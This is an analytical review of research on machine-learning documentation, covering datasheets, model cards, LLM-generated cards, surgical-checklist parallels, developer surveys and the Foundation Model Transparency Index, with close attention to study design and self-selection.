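Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students a deliberately flawed dataset of 171 photographs. Boyd had overrepresented light-skinned men, so about 71% of the photographs appeared to show men and 89% white people. Each participant also got a description of an imaginary jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. They then spent about 25 minutes planning what to do while thinking aloud.

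Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well, which stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white and that the people in them might not have consented. Participants were told that the study was about ethics only at the end of a closing interview.

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the same 11 people would have raised a problem with or without a datasheet, random assignment would put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they raised their first problem, and the other three were looking at the photographs or the description of the task.

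One engineer began by skimming the datasheet and joking about how little of it mattered ("don't care"). After reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." This is the most interesting case for the question of self-selection, because the datasheet seems to have affected someone who was not looking for ethical problems. However, the same engineer had called face detection "fun and scary" within the first minute. Another participant took some comfort from the datasheet's existence, supposing that someone must already have aired the concerns. That participant still read it critically, but a busier reader might have accepted the reassurance and stopped reading.

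The datasheet's effect on people's plans is less clear. All four participants who suggested finding another dataset had the datasheet, and Boyd thinks the extra detail may have given them the confidence to reject the data. But the only participant who considered stopping the project had no datasheet, and neither did four of the six who wanted a person to check the system's decisions. Participants who noticed a problem also didn't always propose a sensible remedy. One engineer looked for a way to automatically darken the skin of people in the existing photographs. Many of these ideas came up only in the interview, and nobody had to build anything.

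In the interview, Boyd asked increasingly direct questions, ending with one about ethical or legal issues. By then all 12 people without a datasheet had raised at least one problem, five of them only in reply to that last question. Everyone with a datasheet had also raised one, except the one person who never opened it. Simply asking, as a checklist does, seems to get most engineers to raise a problem, at least once. Boyd suspects that engineers would eventually answer "no" out of habit if the same question were on a regular form, and suggests asking at irregular intervals instead.

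The experiment shows how a candid datasheet might help attentive readers under unusually favourable conditions. Ten of the 11 recipients read at least some of the datasheet, but Boyd was paying them for an hour of their time and had put it in front of them. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when people were already thinking about racial bias and policing. Boyd also wrote a frank datasheet, whereas most cards on Hugging Face don't cover limits or bias.

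### Downloads after someone adds a card

Liang and colleagues tested model cards on real users. They chose 42 fairly popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card for each model, spending about 40 minutes per card. The new cards averaged just under 600 words. The employee uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. The comparison group was a random sample of 92 similar models whose pages the researchers did not change.

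They used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The formula is

Y = β0 + β1·T + β2·P + β3·T·P

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average weekly downloads before the experiment, so that a few very popular models don't dominate the results. T is 1 for models that got a new card and 0 for the others. P is 1 for the three weeks after the upload and 0 for the three weeks before.

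For a model without a new card, the formula gives β0 before the upload and β0 + β2 after it, so β2 captures whatever happened to everyone, such as a holiday. β1 is any gap between the two groups at the start. The last term counts only for models with a new card in the later period, so β3 is their extra change:

β3 = (change in models with new cards) − (change in the other models)

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the others, so the estimated effect of the cards (β3) was −0.2 percentage points, effectively zero. In the second batch, downloads of models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). The other models showed no significant change, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The 29.0% is the total rise (β2 + β3), so the estimated effect of the cards is 29.0% minus the other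 models' change (β2).

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid the effect in the first batch because fewer people were choosing models that week. This isn't very convincing, since Thanksgiving, on 24 November, also fell within the three weeks after the second upload. More likely, 16 models are too few for a stable average, because one or two that became popular for other reasons could have changed it a lot. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the new cards, and in a small sample this can easily be untrue by chance. The researchers call for larger randomised studies.

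Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that people were using the models more safely. A good warning should deter people for whom a model is unsuitable, so a card that worked as Mitchell and colleagues intended might reduce downloads. Downloads could also rise because clear instructions attracted more people, some of whom ignored the warnings. The employee replaced almost blank pages with full cards, so there is no way to tell which sections caused any rise.

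The experiment is more informative about developers' incentives. If 40 minutes of writing really increased downloads by 29%, documentation would be worthwhile even for a developer who cared nothing about harm. But any detailed card might have the same effect, including one that left out the model's faults.

### Whether reading a code of ethics changes decisions

It is harder to test whether writing these documents changes the people who write them, because the change would be in how they think over the course of a project. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) studied a related but simpler question. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics as a basis for decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers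 to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data, taking code home and being honest with customers. For each, they could choose between two actions or say they were unsure. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' responses to any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars look cleaner during emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

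Knowing about the real case may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues didn't randomize who knew about the scandal, so the students who follow such news may simply be more cautious. Still, the result somewhat supports DrivenData's rule that every default item on its checklist must come with a published case of harm.

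This result is discouraging about whether a page of principles can change behaviour, but it is only indirect evidence about datasheets and checklists. Participants read general principles and made quick choices about invented companies, without answering questions about their own work or discussing it with colleagues. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups, and the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. However, McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

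### Prompting authors while they work

Bhat and colleagues built DocML to influence model card authors during development. It is an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes side by side. DocML displays the sections of a model card next to the code, with a short description of what belongs in each and links to good examples. Authors get a reminder if they try to export a card with empty sections. The add-on also links parts of the card to the code they describe.

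Sixteen people who had previously shared a model took part, eight with DocML and eight without. They first chose between two models and improved an incomplete card, then built another model and updated the card to match. Each task took about 20 minutes.

Three of the eight people with the DocML add-on added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, and none of the eight without it did. By chance alone, all three would be in the DocML group one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from having the add-on until the end of the second task, so it is unlikely to have contributed much to that person's note. There was no sign that DocML improved accuracy. Bhat and colleagues had planted three mismatches between the model card and the code, and the group with DocML corrected nine of a possible 24, while the group without it corrected ten.

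All 16 participants had learned about model cards in a survey beforehand, but that reminder alone led no one in the comparison group to write about ethics. Bhat and colleagues concede that the reminder also made the laboratory a poor place to test the prompts. In ordinary work the prompts might matter more, because nothing else would bring the subject up, or they might matter less, because people would soon learn to click past them. Six of the eight did read the section descriptions, which is promising for a first encounter.

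### When a language model writes the card

DocML leaves the writing to the developer. Newer systems have a language model draft the card, which could remove most of the work of documenting a model. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes MCGenie, which drafts a card from a model's files and any associated research paper. The researchers tested it on 48 popular models that already had long, detailed cards. Of the 48 drafts, 26 (54%) contained no factual errors. The other 22 each had errors in one to three of their 34 sections. Most errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were plausible claims with no support in the files.

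This is probably more accurate than many engineers would manage when tired, but the result looks better than it otherwise would because the test favoured well-documented models and research papers turned out to be the most useful input. The software has far less information to use when an individual uploads a modified model with no paper or notes, and these uploads are the most likely to lack a card.

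The judges were also language models, which may be too lenient. In *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026), both people and language models scored cards from 1 to 5, and the scores were not limited to factual errors. The table compares cards completed by trained annotators with cards written by the researchers' software.

| Judge | Model cards: annotators | Model cards: software | Dataset cards: annotators | Dataset cards: software |
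|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 3.98 | 3.74 | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| Second group of people | 3.50 | 3.32 | 3.70 | 2.74 |
| GPT-5-nano | 4.29 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.33 | 4.46 | 4.31 | 4.48 |

Both groups of people preferred the annotators' cards, while both language models preferred the software's. The human judges were data science students, who may want different things from a card than a hospital or a bank would. Still, their disagreement with the language models is a reason to be cautious about any accuracy figure based only on machine judges.

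The drafts are weakest in the sections that matter most for preventing harm. Toma and colleagues also built MCTidy, which is meant only to rearrange an existing card under standard headings. It introduced invented or misread content into 15 of the 48 sections on ethical considerations (31%), compared with 10% of sections overall. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on writing cards from research papers alone. On average, the models filled in over 70% of the expected fields for basic details but under half for ethical considerations. The highest-scoring model received 4.55 out of 5 on model cards, but it had helped find the evidence for the reference cards, and one of the three machine judges came from the same model family. *MetaGAI* recommends treating such cards as drafts for people to check.

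These tests used language models from 2025, and current ones would very likely make fewer mistakes. But they still couldn't include information that nobody recorded, such as the error rate for older men when a developer never tested the documented model on them.

The solution Zhang, Sattari and colleagues propose could make this problem worse. When a paper doesn't contain the answer, their software adapts text from the cards of similar models. It never borrows a developer's name or contact details, but it may borrow limitations and ethical considerations. A borrowed warning could well be true, since similar models often share faults, and a reader may be better off with it than with nothing. But it is a guess that can look exactly like a finding. If software fills in every blank, suspicious buyers can no longer draw conclusions from blank sections, and counts of completed sections become much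 less informative.

The evaluations of these systems score the text, not what the developer learned, so they don't address Gebru and colleagues' objection that automation removes the need to reflect. Correcting a draft might still make a developer think, and a wrong statement about intended uses could provoke more thought than an empty box. But the developer can also approve a fluent paragraph with one click. A reasonable compromise is to let software fill in the version, licence and test scores, and leave purposes, consent and possible harms to the developer, with prompts like DocML's. That saves less time than full automation because the developer still has to answer the difficult questions.

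### The surgical checklist

Surgery provides a much larger test of whether a short document can change what professionals do. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist intended to improve teamwork and make care more consistent. Eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it, and the researchers compared 3,733 patients from before the change with 3,955 from after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

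By January 2009, the month the results appeared, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up nationwide programmes, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). But in 2014, researchers who studied the checklist's introduction across Ontario hospitals reported no significant reduction in deaths or complications. One of the successful pilot hospitals was in Toronto, in the same province.

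One explanation is that the pilot overstated the benefit. It compared each hospital with its own past, which avoids comparing careful teams with careless ones, but it had no hospitals without the checklist to show what would have happened anyway. In the earlier formula, the researchers could measure β2 + β3 but not separate the two. Staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching, or the hospitals may have been improving for other reasons. There were also few deaths, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after.

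A second possibility is that the benefit was real but depended on the kind of hospital that joins a pilot. Such a hospital probably has a surgeon or manager who wants the checklist to work. *Study: Safety checklist reduces mortality*, a trade article on the pilot, reported advice that a hospital needs "a champion in the OR" (operating room) and support from senior and junior staff. A province-wide rollout also reaches hospitals with no champion. This is the nearest parallel to the worry about AI documentation, because a practice could help the teams that volunteer for it and do almost nothing for everyone else.

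Poor implementation is a closely related explanation. A nurse can tick every box without the surgical team ever stopping to talk, and the hospital can still report that it uses the checklist. Defenders of checklists can fairly say that such a hospital never properly tried one, but this defence is hard to refute. Researchers could compare teams that follow the checklist properly with teams that don't, but the teams that follow it are probably more careful in other ways too, so self-selection would again bias the comparison.

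Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve than some of the pilot sites. That can't fully explain the different results, because the pilot's gains held up when the researchers analysed richer and poorer sites separately, according to Psych Safety, a website that summarises safety research. The checklist may still have helped despite the lack of a significant reduction, since deaths in surgery are rare enough that a study can miss a small improvement. Even a small improvement would be worth having for a checklist that costs so little.

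If the pilot was misleading, early success with an ethics checklist is weak evidence without a proper comparison group. If the problem was implementation, adding a form to the launch process would achieve little unless the company also gave teams time for the discussion and someone with the authority to insist on it. Companies could test a checklist by giving it to randomly chosen teams first and to the rest a few months later, then comparing how many faults each group corrected before release. They would have to count faults the same way for both groups, because teams with a checklist may find and record more of them.

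## Interviews and surveys of developers and reusers

Researchers have also asked developers why they document so little. The most common answer is lack of time. That answer is probably honest but incomplete, because many of the same developers don't know what to write, whom they are writing for or whether anyone will read it.

### Filling in a datasheet at work

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people from four teams at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. They spoke to each person twice, about two weeks apart, and in between asked them to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset from their own recent work.

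Of the 11 datasheets analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers, and its author spent just an hour or two on the questions themselves. Many of the others gave one-line answers, left questions blank or said the writer was unsure. Only one person asked a colleague to check an answer.

Part of the difficulty was scope, since ten of the 14 participants chose a dataset that grew continuously, and datasheets are better suited to fixed ones. When asked over what period the data was collected, one said that collection had begun "when the company was founded". Others had combined several datasets and didn't know which to describe. People who trained models often couldn't say how the data had been gathered, and those who gathered it knew little about its later use. Most also wrote for themselves and didn't explain terms that an outsider would not know.

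Participants mainly wanted to learn from a datasheet whether they had permission to use a dataset, and paid much less attention to whether using it was a good idea. Five answered the question about unsuitable tasks with some version of "no", and hardly anyone connected the questions with possible harms until an interviewer prompted them. This counts against Gebru and colleagues' hope that answering the questions would make people reflect. A few did find the exercise thought-provoking, and one of them began applying the questions to other datasets.

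The format may have made the results worse. Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the questions and fitting them into existing work, but participants received all 51 in a 15-page Word document, with no advice on when to answer each one. Participants wanted something shorter, built into their usual tools and automated where possible. But they also saw little reward for the effort, and one said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

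One team had started writing its own short datasheets after someone developed a model with data whose origin nobody had recorded. The team seems to have learned from this bad experience, which is slight evidence against the idea that only careful teams document their work.

### Incentives at other companies

*Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022) found similar problems among 24 practitioners from companies of various sizes, ten of them outside the United States. Engineers said documentation did not count towards promotion. A startup founder called it a "luxury", and the chief technology officer of another startup expected the board to prefer an extra data scientist to a risk manager. At large companies, people struggled to document older models because the engineers who understood them had left.

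Some clients asked their consultants for thorough documentation, but others told them not to make it a priority. Arnold and colleagues had expected customers to reward suppliers who documented their services, but evidently only some do.

Several companies had got better results with what Chang and Custis call "forcing functions". For example, they required documentation before a launch review or made it one of the tasks an engineer had to finish.

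Chang and Custis interviewed only people whose jobs already involved documentation, so their findings better explain what those people find difficult than why others never start documenting. Complaints about documentation are widespread, though. Bhat and colleagues cite a study of 45 practitioners from 28 organisations that also identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning to use.

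### Developers of generative models

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States and Europe who had documented generative models (those that produce text, images or speech) on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Fourteen had fine-tuned existing models. Nine also let the researchers analyse their documentation.

Many developers were unsure whether to write about bias and limitations. Open-source documentation traditionally explains how to run the software, and users ask each other about the rest. One developer's users skipped the model card and asked on Discord, a chat service, what the model did. Another developer documented ethical considerations at length but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. A third said people approved of such sections but "don't find it necessary".

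Lack of feedback is weak evidence that nobody reads these sections, since people rarely write to thank a developer for a warning. In Hugging Face's *User Studies* from 2022, respondents ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second when asked which sections they look at first. They also found it one of the hardest to write. However, only about eight people responded, and their ranking was close to the order in which the survey listed the sections.

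Developers who wanted to report their models' faults were often unsure how to measure them. One tested a model for gender, race and age bias with a popular benchmark because it was easy to run and allowed comparison with other models. The same developer didn't test how often the model made things up because they had rarely seen companies report that. Another would choose "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document". A developer of a storytelling model left out standard test scores because no benchmark measured good storytelling. That was reasonable, since users would have learned little about the stories from a score on mathematics questions.

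The developers also disagreed about who should document a model that several people had worked on in turn. One acknowledged that a model might treat men and women differently, but saw no need to report it because the training data was public and somebody else might be checking. Another developer's documentation told users to retest the model for their own purpose. A third worried about liability for misuse and wanted a licence that disclaimed all responsibility, and one team pasted the same disclaimer onto every card.

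Each of these positions has some merit, since the original developer can't foresee every use and someone who fine-tunes the model often can't see its training data. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody tests the version that people use.

Some of what Tang and colleagues classify as uncertainty looks more like a decision to stay silent, which better benchmarks would do little to change. One developer asked why anyone would want to share their model's weaknesses. Another, at a startup selling efficient models, thought it was technically possible to measure bias and false statements, but the company put efficiency first because it was easier to market. Others withheld details of their training data because it included copyrighted material or might help competitors.

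General-purpose models have probably made an old documentation problem much worse. Tang and colleagues argue that the problem is now a different one. They say practitioners in earlier studies generally knew what to document but lacked time and support, while developers of generative models often don't know what they can or should report. This contrast is too sharp, since the people Heger and colleagues interviewed already had trouble predicting how others would use their data, and those in Chang and Custis's study found questions about misuse particularly hard.

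Employer support made a visible difference to model cards. At one company, an ethics team tested a model by trying to make it produce offensive content, and helped write the section on its biases and risks. A developer there noted that this was the only section the developers had not written themselves. The ethics team's help made the card better for readers, but the developers missed much of the reflection that writing it was supposed to prompt.

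Tang and colleagues recommend simple shared tests for developers with few resources, and space on the card to acknowledge that a test may not measure what matters. They also suggest public credit for good documentation and defined roles along the chain. For example, whoever fine-tunes a model would report the new test results. Defined roles would address the gap most directly, although a hosting site can't easily make people it doesn't know accept them.

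### Producers and reusers on Hugging Face

In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 reusers, who build those models into software on GitHub (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). Only 22% of producers said they fully documented 81–100% of their models, and just over half said they did so for at least 41%.

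The table shows how often producers said that various reasons kept them from documenting a model fully.

| Reason | Always or often | Sometimes | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Technical complexity of capturing every detail | 38.5% | 23.1% | 38.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% | 12.8% | 59.0% |
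| Unsure what is safe or appropriate to disclose | 17.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% |
| Documentation feels unnecessary for the model | 15.4% | 41.0% | 43.6% |
| Competitive concerns | 12.8% | 5.1% | 82.1% |

These percentages imply that 39 producers answered, so 64.1% is 25 people and 12.8% is five. Time pressure clearly comes first, but its exact share is uncertain with so few answers. Even if the respondents were typical, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 77%.

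Four of the five people who cited competition said it *always* held them back, so it matters a great deal to a small minority. The survey covers people who had chosen to publish their models openly, so its results can't be applied to large companies that keep their best models secret.

Reusers were more worried about documentation than producers were. When asked for their three main concerns about reusing models, 31.6% of reusers chose incomplete or unclear documentation, compared with 18.0% of producers. Reusers' most common concern, chosen by 42.1%, was that a model would not perform as claimed.

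When information is missing, reusers search GitHub, research papers and discussion forums. They also run small tests and, if they remain unsure, often switch to another model. This moves work from the producer to many reusers. Liang and colleagues' employee took about 40 minutes to write a card, so a card like that would save time overall if it spared five reusers ten minutes each, though the producer would do the writing and get none of the time saved.

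A reuser who abandons an undocumented model treats the missing documentation as a bad sign, as the theory of unraveling requires. But the producer may never find out. The model is free, so no sale is lost, and the reuser has little reason to explain the decision. This may be partly why 28.2% of producers said that low demand often or always kept them from writing more documentation.

Only about six of the 70 or so reusers who answered said that choosing a model was hard, while 28 found it easy. Ajibode and colleagues attribute this to workarounds, but some reusers may have found the documentation good enough.

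The two groups also gave significantly different answers about where to find 16 of 20 kinds of information. Some of this disagreement is probably an artefact of the questions. Most producers put test results in the README file, while reusers most often expected them in the model card, but on Hugging Face these are the same file. The disagreement over training settings seems more real. About two thirds of producers described them in the README file, while reusers most often wanted a separate configuration file, which makes it easier to reproduce the training.

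Missing information about parent models affects both groups. Fewer than a third of each group had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent, and at least 40% of each said that the creators of base models had not documented them. One producer complained that "we often don't even know what is in the base models". Someone who wants to write a complete card for a fine-tuned model may therefore lack the information to do so.

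Reusers and producers wanted different remedies. Reusers' first choice was a mandatory template for model cards. One argued that Hugging Face already has a format, so "enforcing it is a small step". Producers preferred naming rules, standard version numbers and a diagram of each model's ancestry, which would help them manage their own releases. Ajibode and colleagues recommend a mandatory card with automatic checks, and research into generating some sections from the files used in training.

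### Who pushes for it inside a company

An individual developer can decide alone to write a model card, but someone in a company usually has to persuade colleagues first. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little formal authority and had to win support through diplomacy.

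Product launches were one obstacle, because teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay its release. A former engineer said that no vice president was willing to let an ethical concern get in the way of a launch.

Performance targets were another obstacle. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics work rarely affected these in a way anyone could prove. One intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by restraining it, but the intern never saw evidence that concrete. Frequent reorganisations, which gave the same intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

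Some of these workers took considerable personal risks. One left a company after realising that if a serious problem surfaced near a launch, they would effectively have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Many said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, lead author of the datasheets proposal, whose departure from Google was widely reported. An engineer who writes a frank section on a model's limits shortly before launch could presumably be in a similar position.

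Self-selection also happened inside companies. Ethics staff worked most closely with product teams that welcomed them, and sometimes gave up on those that were indifferent or frustrated. A director who had never consulted the company's fairness team said it was well managed and such issues "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Even a permanent ethics team may therefore miss the teams that need it most, unless managers require everyone to work with it.

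Participants told Madaio and colleagues that a checklist might give worried staff some standing to object, but perhaps only about the problems it lists. Microsoft's checklist partly avoids this limit by asking whether a system should exist at all. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) draws on research suggesting that official standards can make unlisted concerns seem out of bounds. The researchers asked three company teams and one activist group, 16 people in all, to play a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products, then interviewed them about their usual discussions. Power within the group and ideas about what was in "scope" limited which concerns people raised at work. The game broadened the conversation, but the researchers doubted that it would change any products directly.

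Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, asked what documentation needs in order to help an organisation manage risk. They reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 studies with evidence about their use, with eight in both groups. Documentation could inform reusers, help teams talk to each other, prompt ethical reflection and improve development generally, for instance by making audits easier, but they found little evidence directly linking it to better outcomes.

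One review suggests that documentation needs a reader who can understand it and has the power to act. It cites a study in which a significant proportion of non-technical readers could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. Even someone who understands a warning may be unable to act on it, since a compliance officer can't change the code and a data scientist can't carry out a legal review. Teams could write different versions for different readers, but busy teams may then do all of them badly. They could also give some questions fixed answers that automatically trigger a review, but this risks missing anything the form didn't anticipate.

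Winecoff and Bogen also warn about partly automating documentation. The parts that people still write by hand, such as the reasons for a decision, are often the most important for judging possible harm. These parts will go out of date first if the company gives people no time to revise them. Most of these conditions depend on management already taking the work seriously, so documentation may help most at companies that were already fairly careful.

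### Who answers, and what their reasons can show

Surveys of documentation have a self-selection problem. Ajibode and colleagues sent 697 invitations to producers and received 50 answers, a response rate of about 7%, compared with about 5% for reusers. Nearly half of the emails went unopened. They could also invite only people with a public email address, which they found for 5,981 of the 90,351 accounts that had published language models.

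If r is the response rate, a the share of respondents who fully document nearly all their models, and b the same share among everyone else they invited, the overall share is

p = r × a + (1 − r) × b

For producers, r is 7.2% and a is 22%, so

p = 1.6% + 92.8% × b

The overall share depends almost entirely on b, which nobody knows. If b is 5%, the overall share is about 6%, and if b is 40%, it is about 39%. Inviting people at random, as the researchers did for most of the producers, doesn't solve this, because those invited still chose whether to answer.

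The 22% figure is probably too high. Someone who spends 15 to 20 minutes on a survey partly about documentation is likely to care more about documentation than someone who ignores the email. Producers selected for being active in the previous six months were also more than twice as likely to respond as those chosen at random (14% against 6%). Few models in the repository counts had any text on risks or limits, which also suggests that the figure is too high. But conscientious producers may be stricter about what they call complete, which would lower the figure.

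The survey probably also understates indifference, since people who think documentation is pointless have little reason to answer questions about it. It may understate time pressure too, because the busiest people are the least likely to reply. For reusers, the bias could make documentation look worse than it is, if people with bad experiences were more willing to take part. Ajibode and colleagues reply that 37.9% of reusers were neutral about how easy it is to choose a model. This shows that not everyone in the sample was frustrated, but not that the sample was typical.

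The interview studies have similar problems. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually interested in responsible AI. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The most secretive companies are therefore probably under-represented, although people who had left a company unhappily may have been especially willing to talk. The likely bias makes Heger and colleagues' main result more worrying. Their participants volunteered for an unpaid study of documentation and still mostly wrote thin datasheets, so less interested colleagues would probably have done no better.

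Even a representative survey couldn't show what would make people document more. "No time" usually means that something else seemed more important. A producer might say it because writing a card takes a long time or because it brings no benefit, and templates and automation help only with the first problem. One of Heger and colleagues' participants expected to be able to fill in the minimum and "still be okay", which suggests that extra time alone would not have produced a better datasheet. People also tend to give reasons that reflect well on them, so someone who wants to hide a weakness might say they were too busy.

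We should be similarly cautious about what reusers say they want. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 37.5% of them called documentation critical when choosing a model, second only to the model's size. Yet Chae and colleagues found almost no link between a popular model's downloads and the safety-related wording in its card. Both results could be right if reusers mainly want practical information. The few respondents to Hugging Face's survey mostly said they needed to know a model's task, its training data and how to run it. A mandatory template could satisfy most reusers while leaving the sections on harm as weak as before.

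## The record of the large AI companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers led from Stanford University, has scored AI developers since 2023. In 2025, the researchers asked 23 developers to report on their own openness, and one company worth billions declined, saying its team was too busy. In the latest edition, from December 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

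### How the Index scores a company

A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model, such as Google's Gemini, on which people build other products. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its test results and risks, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about misuse. One indicator is whether the company disclosed its five largest sources of licensed training data, and another is whether it published the results of its risk tests when it released the model.

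Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 decisions. Companies could then respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

The total score measures how much a company discloses, not whether the information is true or reassuring. A company that published alarming risk results would still get the point for publishing them. Every indicator counts equally, so naming the owner of the computers earns as many points as reporting what the model does wrong.

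Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on transparency. Seven wrote their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, because they thought these companies were too important to leave out. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

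Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Much of the gap arises because a company can reveal things in its report that no outsider could have found. But there is self-selection here too, as the companies that wrote reports were probably somewhat more open to begin with. They averaged 4.6 points on six indicators that anyone can check, against 3.5 for the others.

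### How much of the decline is real

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to its 2023 level of 37. These figures exaggerate the decline because the researchers changed both the indicators and the list of companies.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed unchanged, and several of the others became stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

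The change in which companies were scored matters even more. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged only 21.5 points. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points on average, though they would have fallen much further without IBM, which gained 31, and Writer, which gained 16. The other seven lost points: Mistral 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, and the remaining four fewer than ten each. Mistral's score fell partly because its flagship model was no longer open-weight and the company didn't write its own report this time.

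Still, some companies clearly did start disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy used to train its model and the carbon emitted. In 2025, it disclosed none of these and stopped giving the size of its training data. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of request the model should refuse, but Meta published neither a technical report nor a similar list for Llama 4. Stricter marking can't explain these changes, because the companies had stopped publishing the information.

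The decline in disclosure also extends beyond the Index's indicators. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that companies' reporting on environmental impact and bias was sparse and had declined over time. Academics and nonprofits covered bias more thoroughly, but they can't find out where a company got its data or what it paid the people who moderate content.

### Company priorities or customers

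Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than pressures on the whole industry. Their best evidence is the gap between companies: IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. This suggests that copyright lawsuits and competition do not make such disclosure impossible, and that the market does not require it.

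But the companies' scores also vary with whom they sell to. The four that sell their models mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about training data and safety tests. IBM advertises its models on these grounds. Arnold and colleagues, who were at IBM, had predicted the same for FactSheets.

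The evidence that selling to businesses makes AI companies more open is suggestive but limited. Amazon, one of the four business suppliers, scored only 39, less than Anthropic or Google. Another company refused to take part on the grounds that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a firm that sells to businesses. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may also disclose more because they have less to lose. None of them is known for having the most capable model, so openness is one of the few ways they can distinguish themselves from OpenAI.

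The two explanations are compatible. Business customers seem to make openness worthwhile for suppliers that want to compete on it, but they don't penalize secrecy enough to make every supplier open. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* similarly found in interviews that companies often gave disclosure a low priority unless it helped get a product adopted or satisfied a regulator.

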